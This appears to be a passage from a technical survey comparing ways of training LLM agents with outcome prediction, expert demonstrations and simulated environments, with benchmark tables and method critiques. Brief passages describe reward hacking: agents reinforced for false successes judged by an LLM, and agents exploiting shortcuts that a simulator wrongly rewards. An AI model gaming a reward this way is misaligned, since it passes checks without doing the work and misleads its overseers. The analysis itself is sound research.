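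Two other experiments suggest that the ordinary loss can work in WebShop when its weight is low. Ran and colleagues used a weight of 0.02, and the success rate of their 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 37.8 to 40.4 percent. It reached 43.2 percent when the model predicted only the parts of a page that support the agent's next response. *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with a weight of 0.2 and gradually reduced it to zero during training. Ordinary prediction raised WebShop success from 56.8 to 64.5 percent with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues used.

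Wang and colleagues' full method adds a second exercise, in which the agent sees the situation before and after an action and has to name the action. This brought WebShop success to 67.0 percent. To name the action, the model must find what changed on a cluttered page, but it doesn't have to reproduce the product codes. Removing this exercise hurt performance more than removing ordinary prediction in WebShop, but less in ALFWorld, where outcomes follow simple rules. Doubling the starting weight to 0.4 eliminated nearly all of the benefit in WebShop and all of it in ALFWorld.

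### Accurate predictions and good decisions

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that accurate prediction and good decisions are different goals, a more basic criticism that filtering out noise doesn't answer. The output an environment happens to print may leave out what the agent most needs to know.

In one of their ALFWorld examples, the agent has to heat a cup and is standing in front of a closed microwave. If it gives the command to heat the cup, the game prints only that it has heated the cup. In this game, the microwave doesn't need to be open and the cup stays in the agent's hand, so an agent that knows this can go straight to the cabinet where the cup belongs. A model could work this out by predicting many such responses, but the training target doesn't state it explicitly.

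In Cai and colleagues' alternative, before acting, the agent writes down three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its choice. A search then finds relevant records from other attempts, and a 30-billion-parameter model writes a short paragraph that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions where it can. The agent learns to produce this paragraph from the situation alone.

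They compared this with ordinary next-observation training, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both kinds of training came before GRPO. In most runs, the model also briefly trained to imitate 32 expert demonstrations between that training and GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent after GRPO.

| First stage | ALFWorld, with demonstrations | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with demonstrations | WebShop, without |
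|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Next observation | 76.8 | 13.2 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Answers to the agent's questions | 83.1 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 63.8 |

The fall to 13.2 percent shows that learning to predict a game can make a model much worse at playing it. But 32 demonstrations were enough to reverse the fall, and so few could hardly have taught the model how the whole game works. More likely, the model had lost the habit of issuing usable actions, much as Zhang and colleagues' terminal agents did after training on observations alone. ECHO and PaW avoid this by training on reward at the same time, so the result isn't direct evidence against them.

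The other rows are better evidence for the criticism. With demonstrations, next-observation training helped, and training on answers to the agent's questions helped more. Part of that advantage may come from the larger model that writes the answers after seeing many attempts. When a 7-billion-parameter agent's own model wrote the answers instead, the lead in ALFWorld before GRPO was 52.3 to 49.6 percent, which is within the variation between runs.

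### Judging a predicted outcome by its chance of success

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that judges whether an action was a good idea, because a prediction of its result doesn't show this. Suppose the task is to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. If the agent puts the plate away while it is still dirty, a world model might correctly predict that the plate will end up in the cabinet, but the added step is needed to identify that outcome as a failure.

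The method builds on PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the chance of success from any situation. At each step, the agent proposes four actions and carries out the first. A separate world model predicts the result of each action, and the critic estimates the chance of success from there. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate. The method sometimes checks these estimates by returning to an earlier point in an attempt and playing out a different action. It gives little weight to kinds of comparison that have been unreliable.

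With about the same amount of real practice, this raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 63.5 percent with PPO to 87.5 percent. In ScienceWorld, a harder text game about elementary science experiments, the rate rose from 39.3 to 52.9 percent. Gao and colleagues also tested PPO with PaW's prediction loss added. This combination reached 85.4 percent in ALFWorld but only 35.6 percent in ScienceWorld, below PPO alone. Each PaW figure comes from a single run, but the results fit Cai and colleagues' criticism. Plain prediction was nearly as good in ALFWorld, which has simple routines, but didn't help in ScienceWorld, where success depends on meeting the right conditions first.

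In a smaller test of how much the predictions themselves contribute, Gao and colleagues took a partly trained ALFWorld agent and changed only how it chose among its four proposed actions. The agent succeeded 56.9 percent of the time when it took the most common proposal, 66.4 percent when the critic judged predicted results, and 70.4 percent when the critic judged the real results. When the predictions came from a language model with no training on the game's outcomes, the success rate was 61.7 percent. About half of the gain from prediction therefore required no training of the world model on ALFWorld, although the critic had learned from the agent's own attempts.

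Training on the agent's own outcomes supplied the rest, and the outcomes had to be recent. Without the critic's extra training, the agent reached 88.4 percent in ALFWorld and 47.2 percent in ScienceWorld. When Gao and colleagues also froze the world model early in training, the agent reached 76.3 and 38.7 percent in a single run. In ScienceWorld, the frozen model's predictions became less accurate as the agent's behaviour changed. Montgomery and colleagues also found that a frozen model at the terminal fell 4.8 percentage points behind an updated one within 100 steps, and the gap kept growing. The frozen models had also seen less data, which probably explains some of the difference.

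The prediction step may matter less than these comparisons suggest. Gao and colleagues also trained a network to score the four actions directly, without predicting their results. With that network, the agent reached 84.4 percent in ALFWorld and 46.1 percent in ScienceWorld, so much of the benefit seems to come from comparing actions, whether or not their results are predicted. The world model is also separate from the agent, which acts alone once training ends. The results therefore show that predicted outcomes can improve an agent's choices, but not that the agent itself can predict them.

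## Learning from one's own web actions compared with expert demonstrations

An expert who books a flight enters valid dates, fills in every field and reaches the confirmation page. A model trained on thousands of such bookings learns what a correct form looks like but never encounters the error message that follows an invalid date. It will probably need to interpret that message, because it will make mistakes that the expert doesn't.

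Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* to introduce a way to fill the gap. At each step of an expert's record, the model proposes several alternative actions, and software executes each one from the same situation and records what follows. Nobody scores the alternatives, so the method also works on websites that give no reliable sign of success.

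Zhang and colleagues use the recorded outcomes in two ways. In outcome prediction, which they call implicit world modeling, the model first learns to predict what follows each action and then to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model reads the expert's action, the alternatives and the results of each, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce that explanation followed by the expert's action. For example, if a shopper has $20 to spend and the expert clicks on a $15 shirt, the model might explain that an alternative $30 shirt exceeds the budget.

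Both methods keep the expert demonstrations. The experiments therefore compare expert data alone with expert data plus the results of other actions.

### Results on websites

The demonstrations for WebShop, the simulated store, came from 1,571 human shopping sessions. The table shows the percentage of purchases that met the customer's description, before and after a further stage of GRPO.

| Model | Stage | No demonstrations | Demonstrations only | With outcome prediction | With self-reflection |
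|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before GRPO | 0.0 | 41.8 | 60.2 | 52.7 |
| | After GRPO | 3.9 | 82.0 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before GRPO | 0.8 | 51.6 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| | After GRPO | 64.8 | 84.4 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before GRPO | 0.0 | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| | After GRPO | 0.8 | 80.5 | 91.4 | 89.8 |

Before GRPO, outcome prediction added between 4.6 and 18.4 percentage points to imitation alone, and self-reflection added about 11 points with every model.

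WebArena-Lite is a harder benchmark, with 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, an online store, a map and similar sites. The demonstrations came from the best agents on a public leaderboard. Llama-3.1-8B solved 8 tasks after imitation and 14 with either of the new methods. Across five models with up to 72 billion parameters, the gains ranged from 2 to 8 tasks. Any one of these gains could be luck, but the models did better with the added experience in all ten comparisons.

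In both web environments, the model predicted a short summary of the next page, about 345 characters long on WebShop. A summary leaves out most product codes and boilerplate, so it partly serves the same purpose as PaW's filter. These gains are therefore not evidence that an agent would benefit from predicting raw web pages.

### Other environments, fewer demonstrations and later rewards

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison in eight environments, which also included household chores, science experiments, travel planning, customer service and question answering. Both methods beat imitation in every environment with each of three small models, by margins from 0.6 to 18.4 points. Self-reflection helped most with travel planning, where plans have to satisfy a budget and several other constraints. It added 12.8 to 15 points there.

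The advantage also appeared on unfamiliar tasks. In ALFWorld, the household game, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 63.3 percent of unfamiliar tasks after imitation and 78.1 percent with outcome prediction. On familiar tasks, the rates were 80.5 and 85.9 percent. Most other gains on unfamiliar tasks were smaller, and no method succeeded on more than 14 percent of tool-use tasks in which a function or necessary detail was missing or the relevant data was hard to find.

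The model needed fewer demonstrations when it also saw alternatives to the expert's actions. On WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B did better with the new methods and an eighth of the demonstrations than with imitation alone and all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half of them to do so. The difference in training data on WebShop is smaller than these fractions suggest, because each expert step produced about eight prediction examples. An eighth of the demonstrations would supply roughly 15,400 of these, about as many as there are expert actions in the full set. But the extra examples take only some computation to produce, whereas a demonstration takes a person's time.

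On WebShop, models that had seen outcomes earlier kept an advantage after GRPO, even though GRPO gives every model experience of its own actions. The advantage of outcome prediction shrank from 18.4 to 10.2 points for the smallest model, stayed at about 11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and grew from 4.6 to 7.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On question answering, the new methods also finished ahead on average, but not in every case. On MuSiQue, the only question set the models practiced on during GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.7 after starting from imitation, 45.9 after outcome prediction and 46.5 after self-reflection.

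The WebShop table also contains a strong result in favour of demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 0.8 percent with GRPO alone, because it had almost no successes to reinforce. Imitating demonstrations first made it possible for the model to learn from its own actions, and the same GRPO training then took it to 80.5 percent.

### Whose alternatives the model saw

The experience in these experiments is less first-person than the flight example suggests. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Zhang and colleagues drew the alternative actions for outcome prediction at random from the list of permitted actions. In travel planning they executed every valid action, and on WebShop they mixed the model's proposals with random ones. The alternatives came from the model alone only in the remaining environments, including WebArena. Outcome prediction helped in all of these cases. So at least part of the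 problem with the expert's record was that it had no examples of wrong actions and their results, and it didn't much matter where those examples came from.

The alternatives also start from situations that the expert reached, and each lasts a single step. If an agent mistakes one product for another and then makes five more clicks, it reaches a situation this data doesn't cover. The passive Atari players recovered with data from their own games, which included situations that followed from their own mistakes. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) avoids relying on experts in its own comparison by training the model to predict outcomes from complete attempts by the base model.

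Two controls help show whether the outcomes themselves matter. In the first, Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the expert's action to each alternative, without showing it what the alternatives led to. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's success from 47.3 to 53.1 percent on WebShop and from 80.5 to 82.8 percent on ALFWorld, gains roughly half as large as those from outcome prediction. These are the best scores before training collapsed, which happened soon afterwards. In the second control, the model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or results. Training on those explanations lowered success to 25.0 percent on WebShop and 74.2 percent on ALFWorld. A model that has to justify an action without seeing its result can easily invent a reason, which it then learns in training.

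It is harder to judge whether the methods received equal amounts of training. Zhang and colleagues report that each method used the same number of updates as imitation, with one pass through the prediction data first. But ALFWorld had 189,279 prediction examples and only 21,031 expert actions. The stated length of training was two passes through the expert actions, and a single pass through the prediction data covers 4.5 times as many examples, so it is hard to see how the amounts could have been equal there. However, they chose the length of imitation training partly by its results on validation tasks, which makes it less likely that imitation stopped too early.

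### Weaker results elsewhere

Other researchers have found smaller benefits from outcome prediction, and sometimes none. Zhang and colleagues had reported that it raised success on ALFWorld from 78.1 to 82.8 percent on familiar tasks and from 64.1 to 70.3 percent on unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*. Success rose from 84.9 to 85.6 percent on familiar tasks and from 77.6 to 78.1 percent on unfamiliar ones, well within the variation between runs. The main difference was that imitation alone did much better in the repetition, which left less for outcome prediction to add. Self-reflection still added 4.7 points on unfamiliar tasks, but GPT-4o wrote the explanations because Qwen2.5-7B couldn't consistently write coherent ones.

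In Cai and colleagues' experiments, outcome prediction sometimes lowered success. Before any GRPO, their 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 3.1 percent of ALFWorld chores after training on outcome prediction and 32 demonstrations, but 12.0 percent after training on the demonstrations alone. In a separate test on four environments, outcome prediction raised success in ScienceWorld from 70.2 to 79.8 percent but lowered it in WebShop from 94.5 to 83.0 percent. When the model predicted summaries, the loss in WebShop disappeared, but ALFWorld success fell from 33.3 to 20.0 percent. Averaged over the four environments, neither version differed from imitation by more than 1.5 points.

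### Rewarding the meaning of a prediction

Yu and colleagues' own method, reinforcement world model learning or RWML, uses no expert and no task rewards. The model first makes several attempts at each training task. Then, for each action it took, it reasons about what will happen and writes down a prediction. A separate embedding model turns the prediction and the actual outcome into lists of numbers, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. On ALFWorld the reward is

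*r* = 1 if 1 − cos(*E*(prediction), *E*(outcome)) < 0.2, and 0 otherwise

where *E* is the embedding model and cos measures how closely the two directions agree. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning and predictions that earned a reward.

In one RWML example, the model has to predict what it will find on a kitchen countertop, and it predicts a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The game lists two butter knives, two forks, a spoon, a soap bottle and several other things, all numbered. Ordinary next-token training penalizes the model for missing the words "butterknife 2", which it had no way of knowing. RWML requires only a description close enough in meaning.

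Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B and on the tau-squared benchmark with Qwen3-8B. In tau-squared, an agent handles customer-service problems by calling tools and talking to a simulated customer. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | Tau-squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary next-state prediction | 2.8 | 27.9 |
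| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Imitation of the model's own successes | 34.4 | 33.3 |
| GRPO with task rewards | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Next-state prediction, then task rewards | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9 | 43.7 |
| Imitation of experts | 82.5 | 43.7 |
| Expert data with outcome prediction | 83.1 | 43.3 |
| Expert data with self-reflection | 83.3 | 45.0 |

RWML raised ALFWorld success from 13.0 to 32.6 percent, while ordinary next-state prediction on the same data lowered it to 2.8 percent. The data can't explain that difference, but the methods differed in more than their measure of similarity. Ordinary next-state prediction trained the model to answer without reasoning, because the records contain outcomes but no reasoning to imitate. It also did more damage to the model's other abilities, lowering its score on a test of general knowledge by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 for RWML.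 Later training with task rewards reversed nearly all of the harm on ALFWorld.

RWML certainly improved the model's predictions. Human judges who didn't know which model had written a prediction accepted 11 percent of them on ALFWorld before training and 67 percent afterwards. It's much less certain that better predictions caused the model's better performance on the tasks. When Che and colleagues repeated the training with mismatched outcomes or coin-flip rewards, they got most of the gain. With 64 attempts at each chore, the untrained model solved 56.2 percent of the chores at least once, the model trained on true outcomes solved 83.9 percent, and the model trained on coin-flip rewards solved 87.2 percent. On VisualWebArena, a set of website tasks with screenshots, training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts by 14.3 percent relative to the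 untrained model.

A control by Yu and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they rewarded the model just for well-formed output, its ALFWorld success rate rose only to 15.1 percent. But this may be too weak a test. Once nearly every output is well formed, all the rewards in a group are equal and GRPO gets no learning signal, whereas coin-flip rewards still vary within a group and keep changing the weights. The control does show that more exposure to the game's text isn't enough, but it leaves open whether the outcomes have to be true. Nobody has reported the coin-flip test on the tau-squared benchmark.

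### The case for expert demonstrations

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, agents that learned by imitating experts did not do clearly worse than agents that learned from their own attempts, which suggests that first-person action-outcome data is not indispensable. On ALFWorld, imitation scored 82.5 percent and GRPO with task rewards scored 81.0 percent, effectively a tie. On the tau-squared benchmark, imitation led by 43.7 to 38.0 percent. The lead widened to 46.3 against 38.0 percent under the benchmark's official rules, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer and longer conversations allowed.

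The two kinds of training used the same base model and test tasks, but their data differed greatly in quality. ALFWorld's demonstrations are optimal solutions. For the tau-squared benchmark, Yu and colleagues had a model with 235 billion parameters attempt each of the 178 training tasks six times, and kept only the successes. The smaller model thus learned from an agent that scores 50 percent on the test, using attempts already selected with the task rewards. GRPO had to start from a model that succeeds about a third of the time. GRPO training took five days on eight GPUs, on average, so it wasn't short of computation.

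For a fairer comparison, Yu and colleagues kept the learning method the same and also trained each model to imitate its own successful attempts instead of the expert's. This gave 34.4 percent on ALFWorld, far below imitation of the expert, and 33.3 percent on the tau-squared benchmark, about 10 points below it. A weak agent's successes are few and come mostly from easy tasks, so the two sets of data probably differed in size as well as quality. Still, data isn't more useful just because the learner produced it. GRPO reached 81 percent on ALFWorld with the same kind of first-person data, but it also uses the failures and keeps collecting new attempts as the model improves.

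RWML compares better with expert demonstrations than task rewards do. Under the official rules, it reached 45.3 percent on the tau-squared benchmark without rewards or demonstrations, about the same as imitation of the much larger model. On ALFWorld, RWML followed by task rewards reached 87.9 percent and imitation reached 82.5, but the imitation agent had no training on task rewards. Zhang and colleagues combined demonstrations with task rewards for the same base model and reached 91.4 percent on familiar ALFWorld tasks, or 96.9 when they added outcome prediction. RWML with task rewards reached 86.7 percent on familiar tasks. The settings of the two studies differ somewhat, but an agent seems to do best with both demonstrations and data from its own actions. ECHO's overlap with demonstrations on terminal tasks suggests that the two methods teach some of the same things.

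### Changing only who acted

Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of who acted. In the first, Yu and colleagues used RWML to train Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, using either the model's own attempts or those of a script that never made an invalid move. They normally discard most of the outcomes that a briefly trained model can already predict. With this filter, the model succeeded on 34.4 percent of familiar tasks after training on its own attempts and 26.5 percent after training on the script's. Without the filter, it succeeded on 22.0 percent after training on the script's attempts and 3.1 percent after training on its own, compared with 16.2 percent before any training.

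The collapse occurred because 43 percent of the model's own actions were invalid, so its unfiltered record consists largely of rejected actions. After filtering, the model's own record gave a result about 8 points higher than the script's record did. This is some of the best evidence that outcomes of one's own actions have special value, but it comes from one small model in one game, and the script's record may have covered less varied situations.

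The second experiment, from *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from records of play that included the true state of the board before and after each move, and was then trained with rewards. It solved 59.8 percent of the puzzles when the records came from its own play and 20.2 percent when they came from random moves. Trained with rewards alone and given the same description of the board, it solved 52.7 percent.

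However, Chen and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the moves in the random records as well as the states, so it learned true outcomes but also learned to move at random. Every random move also came with the same sentence of reasoning, that the player would push the box to the target. Random actions did help in Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, where the model learned only their outcomes and copied its choices from the expert.

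## Computer-use agents and simulated environments

A terminal usually prints something about the command it has just run. But an agent using a graphical interface clicks and types, then receives a screenshot that may show little of what the action did.

Suppose an agent ticks a box in a settings window and clicks "Save", and the next screenshot looks the same as the last one. The click may have missed the button, the program may still be saving, or it may have saved without displaying anything. The right next step depends on which of these happened, and the agent can't tell without doing something more, such as closing and reopening the window.

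The state can also change without the agent acting. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, includes some in which an email arrives halfway through and changes what the agent has to do. In others, the screen changes after the agent sees it but before its click registers.

An agent can't undo some actions, such as sending a message or deleting an item from a live website. This makes agents harder to train as well as to use. GRPO's comparisons are fair only if every attempt starts from the same state, and an attempt that deletes an item changes the task for the rest. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that most interactive environments have no reliable way to reset.

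Developers train computer-use agents mostly in virtual machines, which they can restore to a saved state. An agent can therefore delete a file and see what happens without doing lasting damage. But it has no reason to avoid deletions unless the reward also penalizes damage.

### How ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning for a model that operates graphical interfaces. The model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. It sees screenshots and can click, type and scroll. In some settings it can also use a terminal and other tools. ByteDance built several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android, along with separate browser environments for games.

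| Practice task | What the agent does | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing | Answers obscure questions by viewing web pages as screenshots | A language model compares the answer with a reference |
| General web use | Carries out tasks on 690 websites | UI-TARS-2 itself judges the attempt |
| Games | Plays small browser games | A script checks the score in the running game |

The game script checks what happened, while the judge for general web use has to infer it from the written history and the last five screenshots. If a form looks submitted but isn't, the same screenshot will probably mislead both the agent and the judge, and the reward then reinforces the actions that left the form unsubmitted.

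ByteDance tested this judge on 300 human-labelled attempts. It got an F1 score of 83.8, where 100 would mean no missed or false successes, and its errors included many false successes. Training still worked, which ByteDance explains by saying that a failed attempt usually contains many correct steps that deserve to be rewarded. That may well be true on average, but it doesn't address mistakes that the judge regularly counts as successes.

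The reinforcement learning used PPO, which gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO in ByteDance's trials. The published objective has no term for predicting the next screen, so in this phase the results of the agent's actions affect its weights only through the reward and how it processes screenshots.

The model already had some first-person experience before this phase. In part of the earlier training, it proposed actions in a live environment, and a human annotator accepted each one or replaced it with a better one. This is close to the expert feedback that Ortega and colleagues recommend for imitators. ByteDance also trained the model to imitate successful attempts from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. Comparing the model before and after the final round therefore shows the effect of further practice, but it can't show what a model trained only on passive data would lack.

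### From browsers to desktops and phones

Most of the browsing and general tasks took place in browsers, but scores also rose on desktop and phone tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | 83.7 | 88.2 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 369 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 116 | 64.6 | 73.3 |

The gains amount to about 17 more desktop tasks and 10 more phone tasks. If each score comes from one independent run, the standard errors of these differences are about 3.7 and 6.1 percentage points, so neither gain is conclusive by itself. Still, all three scores rose, and the real uncertainty is probably smaller because both evaluations used the same tasks.

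ByteDance's conclusion that the agent performs reliably in "previously unseen environments" is too strong. The agent had already learned from desktop and phone examples, so those devices were not new to it, and reinforcement learning in browsers improved skills it already had.

Browser training may not fully explain the desktop and phone scores either. ByteDance made the final model by training several specialist models from the same starting weights and taking a weighted average of their weights. Some of those specialists were trained on games or with terminals and other tools, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* doesn't separate their contributions to the scores.

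In another experiment, ByteDance trained one agent to answer questions using only the screen. A second agent got the same amount of training but had extra tools for half of it. The second agent still did better on screen-only tasks. It can't have learned more about clicking, so it probably learned more from the training with tools about what to look for and when to stop.

### Computer use in 2026

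Agents have since become much better at short desktop tasks. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 79.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists 86.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 working without coding actions, and 90.2 percent for the best system of any kind.

Longer tasks are still hard. The original OSWorld tasks take a person a median of about two minutes, while those in *OSWorld 2.0* take about 1.6 hours. The best agent in the newer benchmark's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and averaged 54.8 percent with partial credit. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 13.9 percent and scored 40.0 percent with partial credit.

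The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* mostly handled individual clicks and commands well. They failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. They spent under 7 percent of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors, and they struggled most when success depended on hidden state. An agent can predict the immediate effect of every action and still lose track of how its actions, and other people's, have changed the machine over several hundred steps.

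Qwen-UI-Agent's behavior also suggests that it has some knowledge of its actions' immediate effects. It can issue several actions at once and see the result only at the end, and it does this in more than 40 percent of its outputs on computer tasks. When it clicks a field, types a name and presses Enter in one batch, the later actions work only if the earlier ones have the expected effects. Those effects may be easy to predict, since an agent can choose to batch only actions whose effects are obvious. But an agent that couldn't predict them at all would be unlikely to succeed this way.

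Alibaba's developers found that phone agents trained in simulated Android systems often fail on real phones, where they encounter pop-ups, permission requests, network failures and apps that change from week to week. They therefore also ran reinforcement learning on more than 100 physical phones with over 150 apps. A separate model reviews each attempt to determine whether the agent or the phone caused any failure.

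The resulting agent completed 92.2 percent of tasks on its developers' own real-phone benchmark. Four leading general models, which presumably had not practised on those phones, completed between 84.7 and 88.7 percent. Practice on real phones seems helpful, although the benchmark favours the agent because the same developers built both. A model can evidently do well on these phones without such practice.

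*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes an action the agent can use to ask the user for confirmation before it makes a payment or uses sensitive data. During training, another model plays the user. With this action, the agent doesn't need first-person experience of serious mistakes to avoid them, provided it recognizes when to ask.

### A model that predicts what environments return

Real phones are slow and unreliable, which is one reason to simulate the environment with a model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* models seven domains: terminals, software repositories, web search, tool calls, Android, websites and desktops. Given the history and an action, the model reasons about what will happen, then writes the environment's response. For the three graphical domains, it predicts a text list of the on-screen elements and their states rather than an image.

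The company's recordings include routine attempts by its own agents, agents' runs on automatically generated tasks, and public records such as terminal sessions. The two later training phases used only the routine attempts. The recorded outcomes are real, but none resulted from the model's own actions, although some of the agents may be closely related to it.

This training made predictions somewhat more accurate. With a language model as judge, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, so a model without this training can predict a good deal about how environments respond, as Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal tests also showed.

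The team then tested whether learning to predict other agents' outcomes helps a model predict its own. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model by rewarding accurate predictions of single responses, and had it act on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In each attempt, they found the turns where the model's written reasoning predicted what the terminal would do, and counted a prediction as correct if it agreed in meaning with the terminal's actual response. Accuracy rose from 69.9 percent before the training to 78.3 percent after it.

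This measure is especially relevant because it covers the results of the model's own commands, whereas the ECHO prediction test used another model's commands. Passive training on outcomes apparently improved these first-person predictions. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that the two versions issued different commands and made predictions at different moments. If the trained version wrote down predictions more often when the answer was obvious, its accuracy would rise without any new knowledge.

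One example shows how a better prediction can help. The task was to make the Postfix mail server deliver messages to a mailing list whose address it was rejecting as unknown. Before training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would be enough, because it wrongly expected Postfix to choose a route before checking the address. It kept changing the routing until it ran out of time. After training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would reject the address first, so it added the address to the table of valid recipients and completed the task.

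Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the gain to better prediction before acting, and the mail example supports this explanation. But the comparison model had no extra reinforcement learning of any kind, so the extra training itself could account for some of the gain. A coin-flip control like Che and colleagues', which produced much of the benefit in a household game, would help test this.

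### Practising inside a simulator

A model that predicts outcomes can also replace the environment while another model trains. The agent chooses an action, the simulator generates the result, and the agent continues from there. Unlike a fixed record, the resulting data includes situations that the agent's own mistakes create. The actions are first-person, but the outcomes are predictions based on other agents' experience.

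Chen and colleagues tested this with a system called DreamGym. For each environment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator on several thousand recorded attempts. For WebShop, the simulated store, the records were 1,600 human sessions and 2,000 attempts by an expert program and a random one. The simulator also looks up similar past experiences, reasons about each action's consequences and determines whether the agent has succeeded. The table gives success rates in the actual test environments after training with GRPO.

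| Environment | Agent | Practice in the actual environment (%) | Simulated practice only (%) | Simulated, then actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.2-3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| WebArena-Lite | Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 |
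| | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 |

Agents that practised only in the simulator did about as well in WebShop as agents that had taken 80,000 steps in the store itself. In ALFWorld, the household game, they did 3 to 9 points worse. After a further 5,000 steps of direct experience in the actual environment, they matched or outperformed the 80,000-step agents in both.

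On WebArena-Lite, which uses working copies of websites, Chen and colleagues write that success rates exceed 30 percent, but their own table shows 9.1 to 14.5 percent for agents trained only in the simulator, including those trained with PPO. The comparison agents also trained under poor conditions. The researchers could run only four sessions at a time, some attempts failed to run properly, and the sites were reset only after all the tasks had been attempted. The experiment shows that a decent simulator can be better for training than a real environment that barely works.

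### What errors can do

Chen and colleagues also derive a bound on how far an agent's results in the simulator can differ from its results in the real environment:

|*J*(real) − *J*(simulated)| ≤ ε(reward)/(1 − γ) + 2γ*R*·ε(next state)/(1 − γ)²

Here *J* is the agent's expected total reward, and *R* is the largest possible reward in a step. The discount γ reduces the value of later rewards. Each ε is the simulator's largest error in any situation, either in the reward or in the probabilities of what happens next.

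If the rewards are perfect, the probabilities are never wrong by more than 1 percentage point, *R* is 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.01/0.01, or 1.8. In tasks where the agent earns either 0 or 1, the results can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.8 guarantees nothing. The formula still shows why long tasks are risky. The effect of errors about the next state can grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter.

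The simulator's average accuracy may also be misleading, because reinforcement learning favours whatever the simulator rewards. If the simulator wrongly accepts a shortcut, the agent will tend to find it and keep using it. For example, if the untrained Qwen model had simulated the mail server, its useless routing rule would probably have worked in the simulation, and the agent would have earned a reward for a repair that fails on a real server.

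Some simulator errors come from how developers clean the training data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* removed turns in which the screen didn't visibly change, because slow machines caused most of them and the simulator would otherwise learn to copy the previous screen. It also removed recordings of graphical tasks disrupted by missing files, web errors or CAPTCHAs. This filtering makes sense for teaching a model what actions normally do, but an agent that practises in such a simulator may rarely see a click that seems to do nothing, or the interruptions that make real phones difficult to use.

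Hidden state is another problem because a simulator can't reproduce the contents of a database that nobody has described to it. When the Qwen team trained an agent on simulated tool calls, its success on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark that uses real software, fell from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. It rose to 36.1 percent when the simulator received detailed instructions, and success on another benchmark, MCPMark, rose from 21.5 to 33.8 percent. The instructions also had the simulator inject errors and withhold some results, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from greater realism.

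### When a false outcome teaches a useful habit

An agent can learn something useful even when outcomes aren't accurate. The Qwen team trained a search agent in invented worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029 with models that don't exist, so it couldn't answer from memory or mistake an invented fact for a real one. On real search tasks, its score for finding individual facts rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same early period of training.

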